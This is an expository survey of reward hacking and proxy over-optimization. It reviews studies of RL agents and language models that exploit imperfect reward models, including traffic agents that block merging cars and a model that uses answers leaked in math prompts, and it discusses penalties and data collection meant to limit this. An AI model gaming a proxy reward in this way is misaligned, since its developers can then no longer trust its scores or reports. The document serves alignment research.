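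In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the motorway. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway, which were more numerous, didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because some cars never got through. The switch from merging to stopping was sudden, much as a small change in a proxy can move the optimum from one corner of a polytope to another.

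Pan and colleagues varied the precision of actions by rounding each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of some number ε, so a smaller ε gave the agent finer control. As ε shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. The agents with finer control therefore found behaviour that was worse for the goal but scored about the same on the proxy, rather than simply getting further along the proxy's gradient.

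This is evidence that having more actions to choose from can make a proxy more harmful, but it is a poor test of the effect of dimension. The agent still set one acceleration for each car it controlled, so the number of coordinates in its action stayed the same. Finer rounding adds dimensions in occupancy space, where each possible acceleration counts as a separate action. If accelerations range from −3 to 3, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 increases the number of actions from 7 to 61. But neighbouring accelerations have nearly the same effects, so the effective dimension may hardly change. A better test would keep the precision fixed, vary the number of cars the agent controls, and measure the angle between the two rewards for each number of cars.

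Pan and colleagues measured correlations instead of angles. In most of their tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated over 30 trial runs, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Proxies with very high correlations did not lead to exploitation, and those with negative correlations led to the most. The correlation was usually lower when an agent reached its highest proxy score than early in its training, so a correlation measured before optimization can overstate how well the proxy will track the goal later.

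## What happens as the optimizer leaves the data the proxy was trained on?

The falling correlations in Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a proxy may point towards the goal where people chose or trained it, but stop doing so as the optimizer moves away.

### Three forecasts

In an online discussion about evolution, two commenters disagreed about what happens as an optimizer leaves the data its proxy was trained on. Both treated the human brain as a product that evolution had optimized to spread genes. The first, who defended evolution's record, modelled a misaligned AI as a vector. In this model, the benefit to the AI's creators is the dot product of the path along which the AI takes the world and the path they want. A more powerful AI travels further, so if the angle between the paths stays fixed below 90 degrees, more power brings more benefit. The commenter cited human brains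 as evidence. A pure gene-spreader would donate to sperm banks and most men don't, yet the human population has grown enormously, and we know of no species that became intelligent and then died out as a result.

The critic answered that strong optimization not only goes further in the same direction but also opens up new options, for which the proxy and the goal are no more closely related than two random vectors. If people could copy their minds into computers, for example, the critic would expect human behaviour to lose all connection with genetic fitness. The critic thinks this connection has lasted only because people have had few such options.

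The defender replied that this was a forecast, whereas the argument from evolution was supposed to rest on history. The defender added that any reasonably aligned agent fails in some imaginable environment. The defender also granted that one published version of the vector model used the wrong distance, because it didn't weight situations by how likely they are. People made the same complaint about the angle that Karwowski and colleagues used. But the defender maintained that misalignment matters only through its total effect on what the creators want.

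That last point is right, and so is the critic's point that past success is weak evidence about options nobody has had before. Neither offered a measurement, but their models lead to different predictions. Suppose the goal has a steepness of 1 and the cosine between the proxy and goal gradients starts at 0.5, so the first 10 units of movement raise the goal by 5. If the cosine stays at 0.5, another 1,000 units add 500. If it shrinks to about 0.001 in size, the typical size for a random pair of directions in a million dimensions, those 1,000 units add or subtract about 1, and the goal levels off near 5. If it falls to −0.1, they subtract 100.

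If the angle between the proxy and goal gradients stays fixed, the goal value should rise steadily. If the angle becomes random, the goal value should level off, and if the cosine turns negative, the goal value should peak and then fall. The critic's random regime therefore leads to a plateau, and becomes a disaster only with a further premise, such as scarce resources or curvature in the goal function.

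### A guarantee that weakens with distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in a way that allows it to fail when optimized. The definition starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

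Their main theorem limits how badly this can go. Let ΔP and ΔG be the changes in the average proxy and goal between the base policy and the optimized one, and let σ_P and σ_G be their standard deviations under the base policy. If the optimized policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then

ΔG/σ_G ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy. If μ₀ and μ are the frequencies of a situation-action pair under the base and optimized policies, χ² is the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ over all pairs. It grows very fast when the optimized policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. If a pair's frequency rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100.

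The proof scales both rewards to have standard deviation 1, then subtracts *r* times the goal from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the goal on the base policy and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any function by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the goal.

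The theorem can also be read geometrically. If situations are weighted by their frequency under the base policy, *r* is the cosine of the angle θ between the proxy and the goal, and √χ² is the length of the move. Let φ be the angle between the move and the proxy's direction. The guaranteed gain is positive exactly when θ + φ is less than 90 degrees, which is Karwowski and colleagues' stopping condition under a different metric. The move can therefore be up to 30 degrees from the proxy's direction when the correlation is 0.5, but only about 0.6 degrees when it is 0.01.

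In this space the proxy and the goal are fixed vectors, so the angle between them never changes. But the optimizer's path turns, because no frequency can fall below zero. The vector model's claim that more optimization brings more benefit could therefore be wrong even though the dot product is fixed.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the KL budget grows. Suppose scores are Gaussian, *r* is 0.95, and the optimizer uses the best possible tilt towards the proxy. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the proxy rises by 0.45 standard deviations and the goal must rise by at least 0.32. With 2 nats, the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations, but √χ² is already 7.3, and the theorem allows the goal to fall by 0.3. The goal won't necessarily fall, though. If the proxy and the goal are both linear, the goal rises by 1.9.

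Laidlaw and colleagues tested what happens in practice on five tasks. Three were the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations from Pan and colleagues' study. In the fourth, a language model optimized a small reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. The fifth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives median true rewards over five runs:

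| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy, but in all five tasks, optimizing the proxy without a penalty left the true reward lower than the base policy's. The overall change from the base policy to the optimized one therefore had a negative cosine with the goal, which is worse than being perpendicular to it. These results don't show how often such optimization fails in general, because the researchers picked tasks in which they expected reward hacking.

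With the penalty, the true reward rose in all five. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the gain was about 85 percent of what training on the true reward achieved, but in the COVID task it was only 11 percent. The language model gained 0.6 points with the penalty but lost 7.2 without it. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who can't measure the goal would have to guess which strength is best.

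The usual KL penalty on individual actions did almost as well for the language model, at 16.81, but in the insulin task it left the true reward slightly below the base policy's. Slightly smaller doses change each action only a little, but over time they take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

### The rise and fall of the true score

The best-known measurements of over-optimization date from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized language models against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.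 Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fit the true score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Multiplied out, the best-of-n formula is αd − βd², a linear gain minus a quadratic loss. The quadratic goal in the section on small cosines gave the same shape, with √KL in place of the step length. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve comes down more slowly and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. (That formula can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinite slope.)

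The two may have different causes despite their shared shape. In the quadratic model, the proxy is linear and the goal curves in every direction. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reward models scoring answers inaccurately when they are unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

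That example has an exact solution. Let L be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, and assume it follows a bell curve. The proxy is L, and the goal is L − 0.1L², so extra length helps up to a point. Optimizing the proxy moves the average length to some value *m*, at a KL divergence of m²/2, and changes the average goal by m − 0.1m². This is the best-of-n formula with α = √2 and β = 0.2. The last column shows the correlation between the proxy and the goal across the model's answers at that stage.

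| Average length | KL divergence (nats) | Change in goal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.6 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 8 | +2.4 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 12.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | +2.4 | −0.82 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | −0.99 |

The correlation between the proxy and the goal starts close to 1, is near zero only around the peak, and ends close to −1. The example has just one dimension, so a true score can rise and fall like this without high-dimensional geometry.

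The link between the peak and the correlation holds for any optimizer that uses the best tilt for its KL budget. Each extra point of proxy score then changes the true score by the covariance of the two scores divided by the proxy's variance, both measured on the model's current answers. The true score therefore stops rising when the current correlation reaches zero, and it falls only while that correlation is negative. If the correlation faded to zero and stayed there, the true score would level off.

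Independent noise in the proxy can't make the expected goal value fall either, if the goal and the noise are both Gaussian. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected goal value by the goal's share of the proxy's total variance, a share that can be small but not negative.

How long a proxy stayed useful was partly separate from how useful it was at first. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at a KL divergence of one nat, and it was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, but β shrank steadily as the reward models grew. Larger reward models were therefore hardly more useful near the start, but they stayed useful for longer.

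The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with about the same gap between proxy and true scores. Having five times as many weights would shrink the typical cosine between random directions in weight space by a factor of 2.2. If near-orthogonality in weight space caused over-optimization, the larger model should have done noticeably worse. This compares only two sizes, but it is evidence against treating the number of weights as the relevant dimension.

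Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase its KL divergence without raising the proxy score or the true score. These changes are perpendicular to both the proxy and goal gradients, so they reflect an inefficient optimizer more than a bad proxy. The two methods' true scores look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence.

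### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust a language model directly on human comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the goal. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n shape, did about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length isn't the whole problem.

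More human comparisons raise the peak, though slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For their smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation, and one in log M explained 99.0 percent. These fits are too close to show which is right, but both imply much slower than proportional growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40 percent. Growth remained slow when the researchers made the simulated judges inconsistent enough to reverse a third of the labels.

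The theoretical model comes close to the random pair the critic predicts. Because it treats answers as independent, comparisons within the data give no information about answers outside it. An optimizer that moves to those outside answers gets average quality, however highly the proxy scores them, so the true score levels off. Real answers resemble one another, so a reward model's mistakes can extend beyond the data in a consistent direction, and the true score can fall below its peak.

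In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) replace the √KL rule with an exact formula. When a developer maximizes a score minus *k* times the KL divergence, the score's gain at the optimum is *k* times the sum of two KL divergences between the original and optimized models, one in each direction. For Gaussian scores, this formula reduces to the old one, σ√(2KL), so the correction matters only for other distributions, although they present it as disproving the √KL rule.

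A second formula in the paper is more useful for following the goal. It gives the change in any quantity G, after optimizing P, as a covariance on the original model's answers:

change in G = Cov(G, e^(P/k) / average of e^(P/k)).

A developer who can judge G on a sample of the original model's answers can forecast the effect of optimizing P before training. In the experiments, estimates of a reward's own gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 answers per question, but needed more when the penalty was weak. A weak penalty gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers, which a sample may not include, so the forecast is least reliable when the optimizer moves furthest from the original model's usual answers.

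The exponential also makes small errors important. For every point by which the proxy overrates an answer, optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward multiplies that answer's relative probability by e^(1/k). That factor is about 2.7 if *k* is 1 and 22,000 if *k* is 0.1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at every KL divergence they tested, while two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it. The argument that a falling true score implies a negative correlation assumes a nearly optimal tilt, so it is better supported for the best-of-n curves than for the reinforcement learning ones.

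### Errors too rare to affect the correlation

A proxy can also fail without any negative correlation. Kwa and colleagues describe this for heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, a KL budget doesn't protect the goal.

For example, suppose the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, which exceeds any threshold t above 1 with probability 1/t³. The optimized model produces answers whose error exceeds t with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before.

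| Threshold t | Original frequency | New frequency | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average score | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 15 | 3,160 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 15 | 31,600 |

The same rise in score requires less KL divergence as the errors become rarer and larger, so even a tiny KL limit can't prevent it. The goal value doesn't change, because the overrated answers are no better or worse than average. A Gaussian score could rise by only about half a standard deviation at 0.15 nats, whereas a 15-point rise is about 17 standard deviations of this error.

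Measuring the correlation in advance would not reveal the problem. The error's standard deviation is 0.87, so if the goal's standard deviation is 100, the correlation between the proxy and the goal is 0.99996. A developer who sampled a million answers would probably see no error above 1,000. The last column shows why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL divergence. A function's average can't rise by more than its standard deviation times √χ², so limiting χ² also limits this kind of exploitation as long as the error's variance is finite.

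The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so heavy-tailed error is an unlikely explanation of the over-optimization curves. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the goal without limit. Because true scores in practice peak and then fall, they conclude that the errors probably depend on the goal. They acknowledge other explanations, such as extreme scores that their search missed.

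If the size of the proxy's error depends on an answer's quality, optimization can suffer even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In one example, the goal follows a standard bell curve. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and is zero for all other answers. As the optimizer demands higher scores, it ends up accepting almost only overrated middling answers, so the average goal can't rise more than one standard deviation above the mean. The average goal would rise without limit if the errors were equally large for all answers, so in this example making the proxy more accurate for the best answers makes optimization less effective.

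Kwa and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to build reward models whose errors are orthogonal to human preferences, so that highly scored answers would not be worse. Orthogonality, usually a worry, would be an improvement here, because an error perpendicular to the goal only wastes effort, while the errors behind the over-optimization curves apparently point partly against the goal.

### Is proxy compression the same argument?

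The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains these failures with the proxy compression hypothesis. Human objectives depend on many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a simpler score, which loses information, so different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might get the same score from an evaluator that checks only the final answer. Optimization pushes the model towards such blind spots. If developers retrain the evaluator during optimization, the evaluator and the model may adapt to each other without removing the blind spots.

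This resembles the geometric argument, since both involve a complicated goal and a much simpler proxy, but they describe different mistakes. If the goal depends equally on 1,000 features and the proxy includes only ten of them, the cosine between their gradients is √(10/1,000), or 0.1. The cosine is also 0.1 for a proxy that includes all 1,000 features but gives the same weight to 99,000 irrelevant ones. The first proxy omits most of what matters but rewards only things people want, whereas the second mostly rewards irrelevant changes, which is the waste that near-orthogonality describes. Compression explains the first mistake, but the survey's examples, such as needlessly long answers, often look more like the second.

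Any goal that assigns a single number to each outcome gives many behaviours the same score, so a proxy isn't defective just because it does too. The problem arises when the proxy gives the same score to behaviours that the goal distinguishes. Even then, equal scores don't favour a fabricated proof over a valid one. Wang and colleagues argue that optimizers favour fabrication because it is easier. That is a premise about how hard each behaviour is for the optimizer to reach, and it does not follow from compression.

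The hypothesis is best read as a separate explanation of why evaluators have blind spots. It doesn't assume that the proxy's direction is random, and it gives no formula for when the true score should start to fall. It is compatible with either a small or a large cosine between the proxy and goal gradients. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, a proxy that omits half of the goal's attributes has a cosine of 0.71 and still does harm under a resource limit.

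### Decay, reversal or extremes?

The evidence favours the cosine between the two gradients turning negative over it decaying to near zero. The true score fell below its starting level in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' tasks, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the strength of the decline changed smoothly with reward model size. If the cosine were random, it would be slightly positive as often as slightly negative, so some true scores would drift up after the optimizer left the data and others would drift down. The regularity of the declines suggests that the proxy's errors are systematic. Once the optimizer has used up the changes that raise both scores, it selects the answers that the proxy overrates most, and these are often bad in similar ways.

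The true reward can plateau, as in the legal-reasoning experiment from the previous section, where it hardly moved while the proxy rose steadily. But that proxy had almost no correlation with the goal to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show good alignment decaying to nothing. Failures driven by rare, enormous errors are still mathematically possible, but the tested reward models have not shown them.

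The critic was therefore right that an initial alignment need not last, but probably wrong about what replaces it. The language-model evidence is limited, though, because most of these studies measured the goal cheaply by using a larger reward model in place of people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough optimization, a language model could exploit their larger reward model too. The curves show how a small model's judgement diverges from a larger model's, and they leave out any mistakes that both models share. The "true" score in such an experiment could therefore still be rising when the score people would give is already falling.

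## Can a proxy be trained so that its gradient follows the goal?

Researchers usually fit a proxy by matching its values to the goal's values on a set of examples. Some have also tried to correct the proxy's gradient, but all their methods face a limit that can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose two goals have the same slopes in every direction the data cover and opposite slopes in the uncovered directions. Their gradients are c + h and c − h, where c is the covered part and h is perpendicular to it. Both goals would have produced the same data, so a method that uses only the data returns the same proxy for both. If p is that proxy's gradient, scaled to length one, the average of its cosines with the two goals' gradients is

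p · c / ‖c + h‖ ≤ ‖c‖ / ‖c + h‖ = √α,

where α is the share of each goal gradient's squared length that lies in covered directions. At least one of the two cosines is therefore no larger than √α. If α is one half, no training method can guarantee a cosine above 0.71.

A proxy that fits the covered directions perfectly and is flat in all the others reaches this limit. To do better, developers need evidence about the goal in the uncovered directions. If they have good reason to think the goal is flat there too, α is 1 and the flat proxy is already right.

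### Learning from people's responses

Some of that evidence can come from watching how people respond to a proxy. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) studies a decision-maker, such as a car insurer, who publishes a scoring rule and sees how people change to get better scores. A rule with weights ω gives a person with features x the score ω · x. Effort a costs ½‖a‖², as in the model of incentive pay. If people can change each feature separately, they move by exactly ω, so the weights set the direction in which everyone moves.

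Suppose the insurer can see how much training drivers have had and how much of their driving they do in a minivan, but not how cautious they are. All three are measured in standard deviations. Each unit of training makes a driver 1 point safer, and each unit of caution 3 points safer. Training is uncorrelated with the other two, but minivan driving has a correlation of 0.8 with caution. (Shavit and colleagues use a similar example, in which minivan drivers are often worried parents.) The best linear prediction of safety is then training plus 2.4 times minivan driving, because 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

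But buying a minivan to get cheaper insurance doesn't make anyone more cautious, so the goal's gradient is (1, 0). The table compares the best predictor with a rule that rewards only training. Both rules have length one, so drivers put the same effort into each.

| Weights on training and minivans | Correlation with safety | Cosine with the goal's gradient | Rise in average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
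| 0.38 and 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |

The rule that predicts best achieves 38 percent as much improvement as the worse predictor. Comparing averages before and after drivers respond would reveal the problem, since with the original weights of 1 and 2.4, the average score rises by 6.76 points and average safety by only 1. Measuring the correlation again wouldn't reveal it, because every driver moves by the same amount and the correlation stays at 0.82.

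Shavit and colleagues' method finds the better rule by experiment. The insurer records average safety with no rule, then publishes a series of rules that each reward a single feature. In the example, rewarding training raises average safety by 1 and rewarding minivans leaves it unchanged, so three rounds are enough to find the goal's gradient.

They prove that *d* + 1 rounds are enough for *d* visible features, and an insurer can run the rounds at the same time on separate groups of customers. But for a given accuracy, the number of people in each round grows in proportion to *d*, so the total grows roughly as *d*². That may be practical for the questions on an insurance form, but not for the millions or billions of coordinates in the geometric argument.

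The method also works if one action changes several features, including hidden ones. Let the matrix M convert effort into changes in features, and let ω* list each feature's true effect on the outcome. A rule with weights ω changes people's features by MMᵀω, and the best rule of a given length is proportional to the part of MMᵀω* that covers the visible features.

In Shavit and colleagues' own version of the minivan example, the insurer also sees who owns a car and who has a motorcycle licence. Having a licence makes drivers safer by 1 point, and owning a car has no effect of its own. But buying a new car makes people drive more defensively, which adds 2 points, and learning to ride a motorcycle makes them more reckless, which subtracts 2. By the formula, the best rule rewards car ownership and penalizes motorcycle licences, with weights in the ratio 2 to −1, even though having a licence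 makes drivers safer.

A feature can also be worth rewarding if it is an effect of the goal and not a cause. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) analyses a chain in which a cause raises the outcome, which then raises another feature. In a school, for example, teaching raises understanding, which raises test scores. If an hour of teaching and an hour of exam drill raise scores equally, and only teaching raises understanding, rewarding scores leads to equal amounts of each. The score's gradient then has a cosine of 0.71 with the goal's gradient, so rewarding scores is useful if the school can't observe the teaching itself.

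### Flattening the uncovered directions

Image classifiers show what can happen when training flattens a proxy in uncovered directions. In adversarial training, developers alter images slightly to make a network fail, then train the network to classify the altered images correctly. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a network trained this way to generate and edit images by changing the pixels step by step along the gradient of the score for the category they wanted. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) write in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that the same procedure with an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible and meaningless changes.

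Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trace the difference to directions that leave the manifold of natural images. They prove that, for very small random changes to an image, the off-manifold share of a network's squared response equals the off-manifold share of its gradient's squared length. If a network does not respond to off-manifold changes, its gradient therefore lies along the manifold.

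One form of robust training adds λ‖∇P‖² to the training error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies equally to slopes in all directions. Flattening the network along the manifold makes it harder to tell categories apart, whereas flattening it off the manifold does not raise the training error. A moderate penalty therefore removes mostly off-manifold slopes. If those slopes were random, they lengthened the proxy's gradient without changing, on average, its dot product with the goal's gradient, so removing them raises the cosine between the two gradients.

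The effect can be large even in a linear fit. The earlier data set has ten coordinates of variance 1 and 9,990 of variance one millionth, with a million examples and labels whose errors have standard deviation 1. Adding a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights multiplies the fitted weight on a coordinate of variance *s* by *s*/(*s* + λ). With λ = 0.0001, the ten large-variance weights hardly change and the others shrink to about 1 percent of their size. The table gives the cosine between the proxy's gradient and the goal's for two goals.

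| What the goal depends on | Cosine without penalty | Cosine with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The ten high-variance coordinates | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| All 10,000 coordinates equally | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The penalty makes the proxy almost perfect for one goal but spoils it for the other. The correlation between proxy and goal is above 0.999 in all four cases, so testing the proxy on more data of the same kind would hardly show whether the penalty had helped. To rely on the penalty, developers have to know or assume that the goal is nearly flat along the low-variance coordinates.

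Srinivas and colleagues measured how the penalty used in robust training affects networks that classify small colour photographs. With little or no penalty, the networks responded more strongly to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold. As the penalty grew, the response to off-manifold changes fell, while the response to changes along the manifold stayed about constant. When the penalty passed a certain strength, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped steeply.

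To judge whether the gradients were meaningful, the researchers compared them with the gradients of an image-generating model, using a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The similarity rose with the strength of the penalty up to an intermediate value, then fell. This is good evidence that robust training changes a gradient's direction in a useful way, but a gradient can look like part of a natural image without having a high cosine with the goal's gradient.

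The researchers came closer to testing a goal by adding the letter "A", which had nothing to do with the correct answer, to images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. The researchers knew that the goal was flat in the directions that changed only the letter. Assuming the same for a reward model is much riskier, because its uncovered directions include kinds of answers that the judges never compared, some of which could be dangerous.

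### Matching differences instead of values

Engineers often have to design molecules or robots from a fixed set of past experiments. They fit a surrogate, which is a proxy that predicts a design's quality, and then improve a design by following the surrogate's gradient. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, compare this search with one that follows the goal's own gradient from the same starting point. After *m* steps of size λ, they prove, the goal values that the two searches reach differ by at most

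mλℓ(1 + λμ)^(m−1) × (largest error in the surrogate's gradient),

where ℓ is the goal's greatest steepness and μ limits how quickly its gradient can change. The error at a given design is the length of the difference between the two gradients. It is a stricter test than the angle, since a surrogate whose gradient is always twice the goal's has a cosine of 1 but a large error. The bound also depends on the worst error anywhere, including at designs unlike any in the data.

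The difference in quality between two designs equals the integral of the goal's gradient along the line joining them. MATCH-OPT trains a surrogate so that the integral of its own gradient along such lines matches the recorded differences. Training concentrates on sequences of designs that run from poor to good, because the later search must also move from poor designs to good ones.

However, the surrogate's slopes along a line also add up to the difference between its values at the two ends. Apart from numerical approximation, MATCH-OPT therefore matches differences in value, much as a reward model fitted to comparisons does. It does not directly constrain slopes perpendicular to all the lines between recorded designs.

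Hoang and colleagues tested MATCH-OPT against nine other methods on six tasks, including robot bodies, superconductors and DNA sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs and was ranked by its best one. MATCH-OPT's average rank was 2.8, ahead of 3.7 for the next method, though it came first on only one task. For a four-legged robot it scored 0.93, compared with 0.27 for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate, but on one DNA task plain ascent scored 0.97 and MATCH-OPT 0.92. MATCH-OPT's training matches differences in value, and adding an ordinary term that matches the values themselves improved its best design on four of the six tasks.

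Hoang and colleagues measured the gradient error directly only on a mathematical test function with four inputs. MATCH-OPT and ordinary regression had about the same error when the test points came from the same normal distribution as the training points. MATCH-OPT had a lower error on points from narrower normal distributions, which they describe as outside the training distribution. But those distributions had the same centre as the training data, so most of the test points lay where training points were densest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the gradient's accuracy beyond the training data.

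In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) penalize surrogates that are too sharp, as measured by the length of a gradient, and report improvements of up to 9.6 percent on design tasks.

MATCH-OPT did badly when data were scarce. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods, giving them only the worst 1 percent of the designs in each data set. MATCH-OPT's average rank was 6.9, worse than plain gradient ascent's 5.2. The paper's own method, OptBias, averaged 1.3. It assumes that quality varies smoothly from design to design, generates many artificial goals that fit the few real measurements, and trains the surrogate on paths along which those goals increase. It then adjusts the surrogate to the real data.

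The assumption of smoothness gives OptBias information about slopes that is missing from the data, but this wasn't enough without a training method that could use it. When Fadhel and colleagues trained a surrogate on all the artificial goals at once, instead of training it to adapt quickly to each, it did no better than MATCH-OPT on three RNA design tasks.

### Collecting judgements where the optimizer goes

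Developers can also use the optimizer to find which directions need more data. In a linear example, a single new label can be enough. The earlier proxy with a cosine of 0.032 has correct weights on ten coordinates and unwanted weights of +1 or −1 on 9,990 others. Suppose those others never vary in the data. A step of length one along the proxy's gradient then raises the goal by 0.1 points instead of the predicted 100.

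If the developers add this result to the old data and continue training from the current weights, the cosine rises to 1. The old data fix the slopes on the ten coordinates, so training has to correct the whole discrepancy by changing the weights along the uncovered part of the step. That part contains all the proxy's mistakes, so they disappear together. A label for a randomly chosen uncovered direction would typically remove only one part in 9,990 of the squared error. If the developers trained only on the new result, the weights would shrink by a factor of 1,000 but keep their direction, and the cosine would stay at 0.032.

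New data can also correct systematic errors. In the earlier example where extra length helps only up to a point, answers ten standard deviations longer than average are far too long. A linear reward model fitted to answers around that length would have a slope of −1 and so favour shorter answers.

Real reward models aren't linear and human labels are noisy, so developers repeat the process. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model and even smaller reward models as proxies, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, the large reward model chose the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized against it. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

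In the first round, the true score became negative once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Part of the benefit came from having more comparisons, which reached 4,000 by the end. But proxies trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, also kept the true score positive. This suggests that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, though Wolf and colleagues ran that version only four times.

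The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Restarting each round of optimization from the original language model was most reliable. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, using a sample of the comparisons from all rounds, the average true score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. A better proxy doesn't automatically undo the damage from following a worse one, partly because long optimization leaves a model with less varied answers to learn from.

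Every round requires new judgements of the goal. In this experiment they came from the large reward model and were always correct, because its outputs defined the goal. If human judges consistently prefer flattery, training the proxy on more of their comparisons will make it reproduce that preference more accurately.

### Restricting the optimizer

Developers can also leave the proxy unchanged and limit the directions in which the optimizer moves. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answers, so the model could earn the reward by using the leak instead of solving the problem. They measured its true reward on problems without leaks.

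They first trained the model for a few steps on clean examples and found the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they projected each gradient onto one, five or ten of these trusted directions, emphasizing those in which the weights had changed most during the clean steps.

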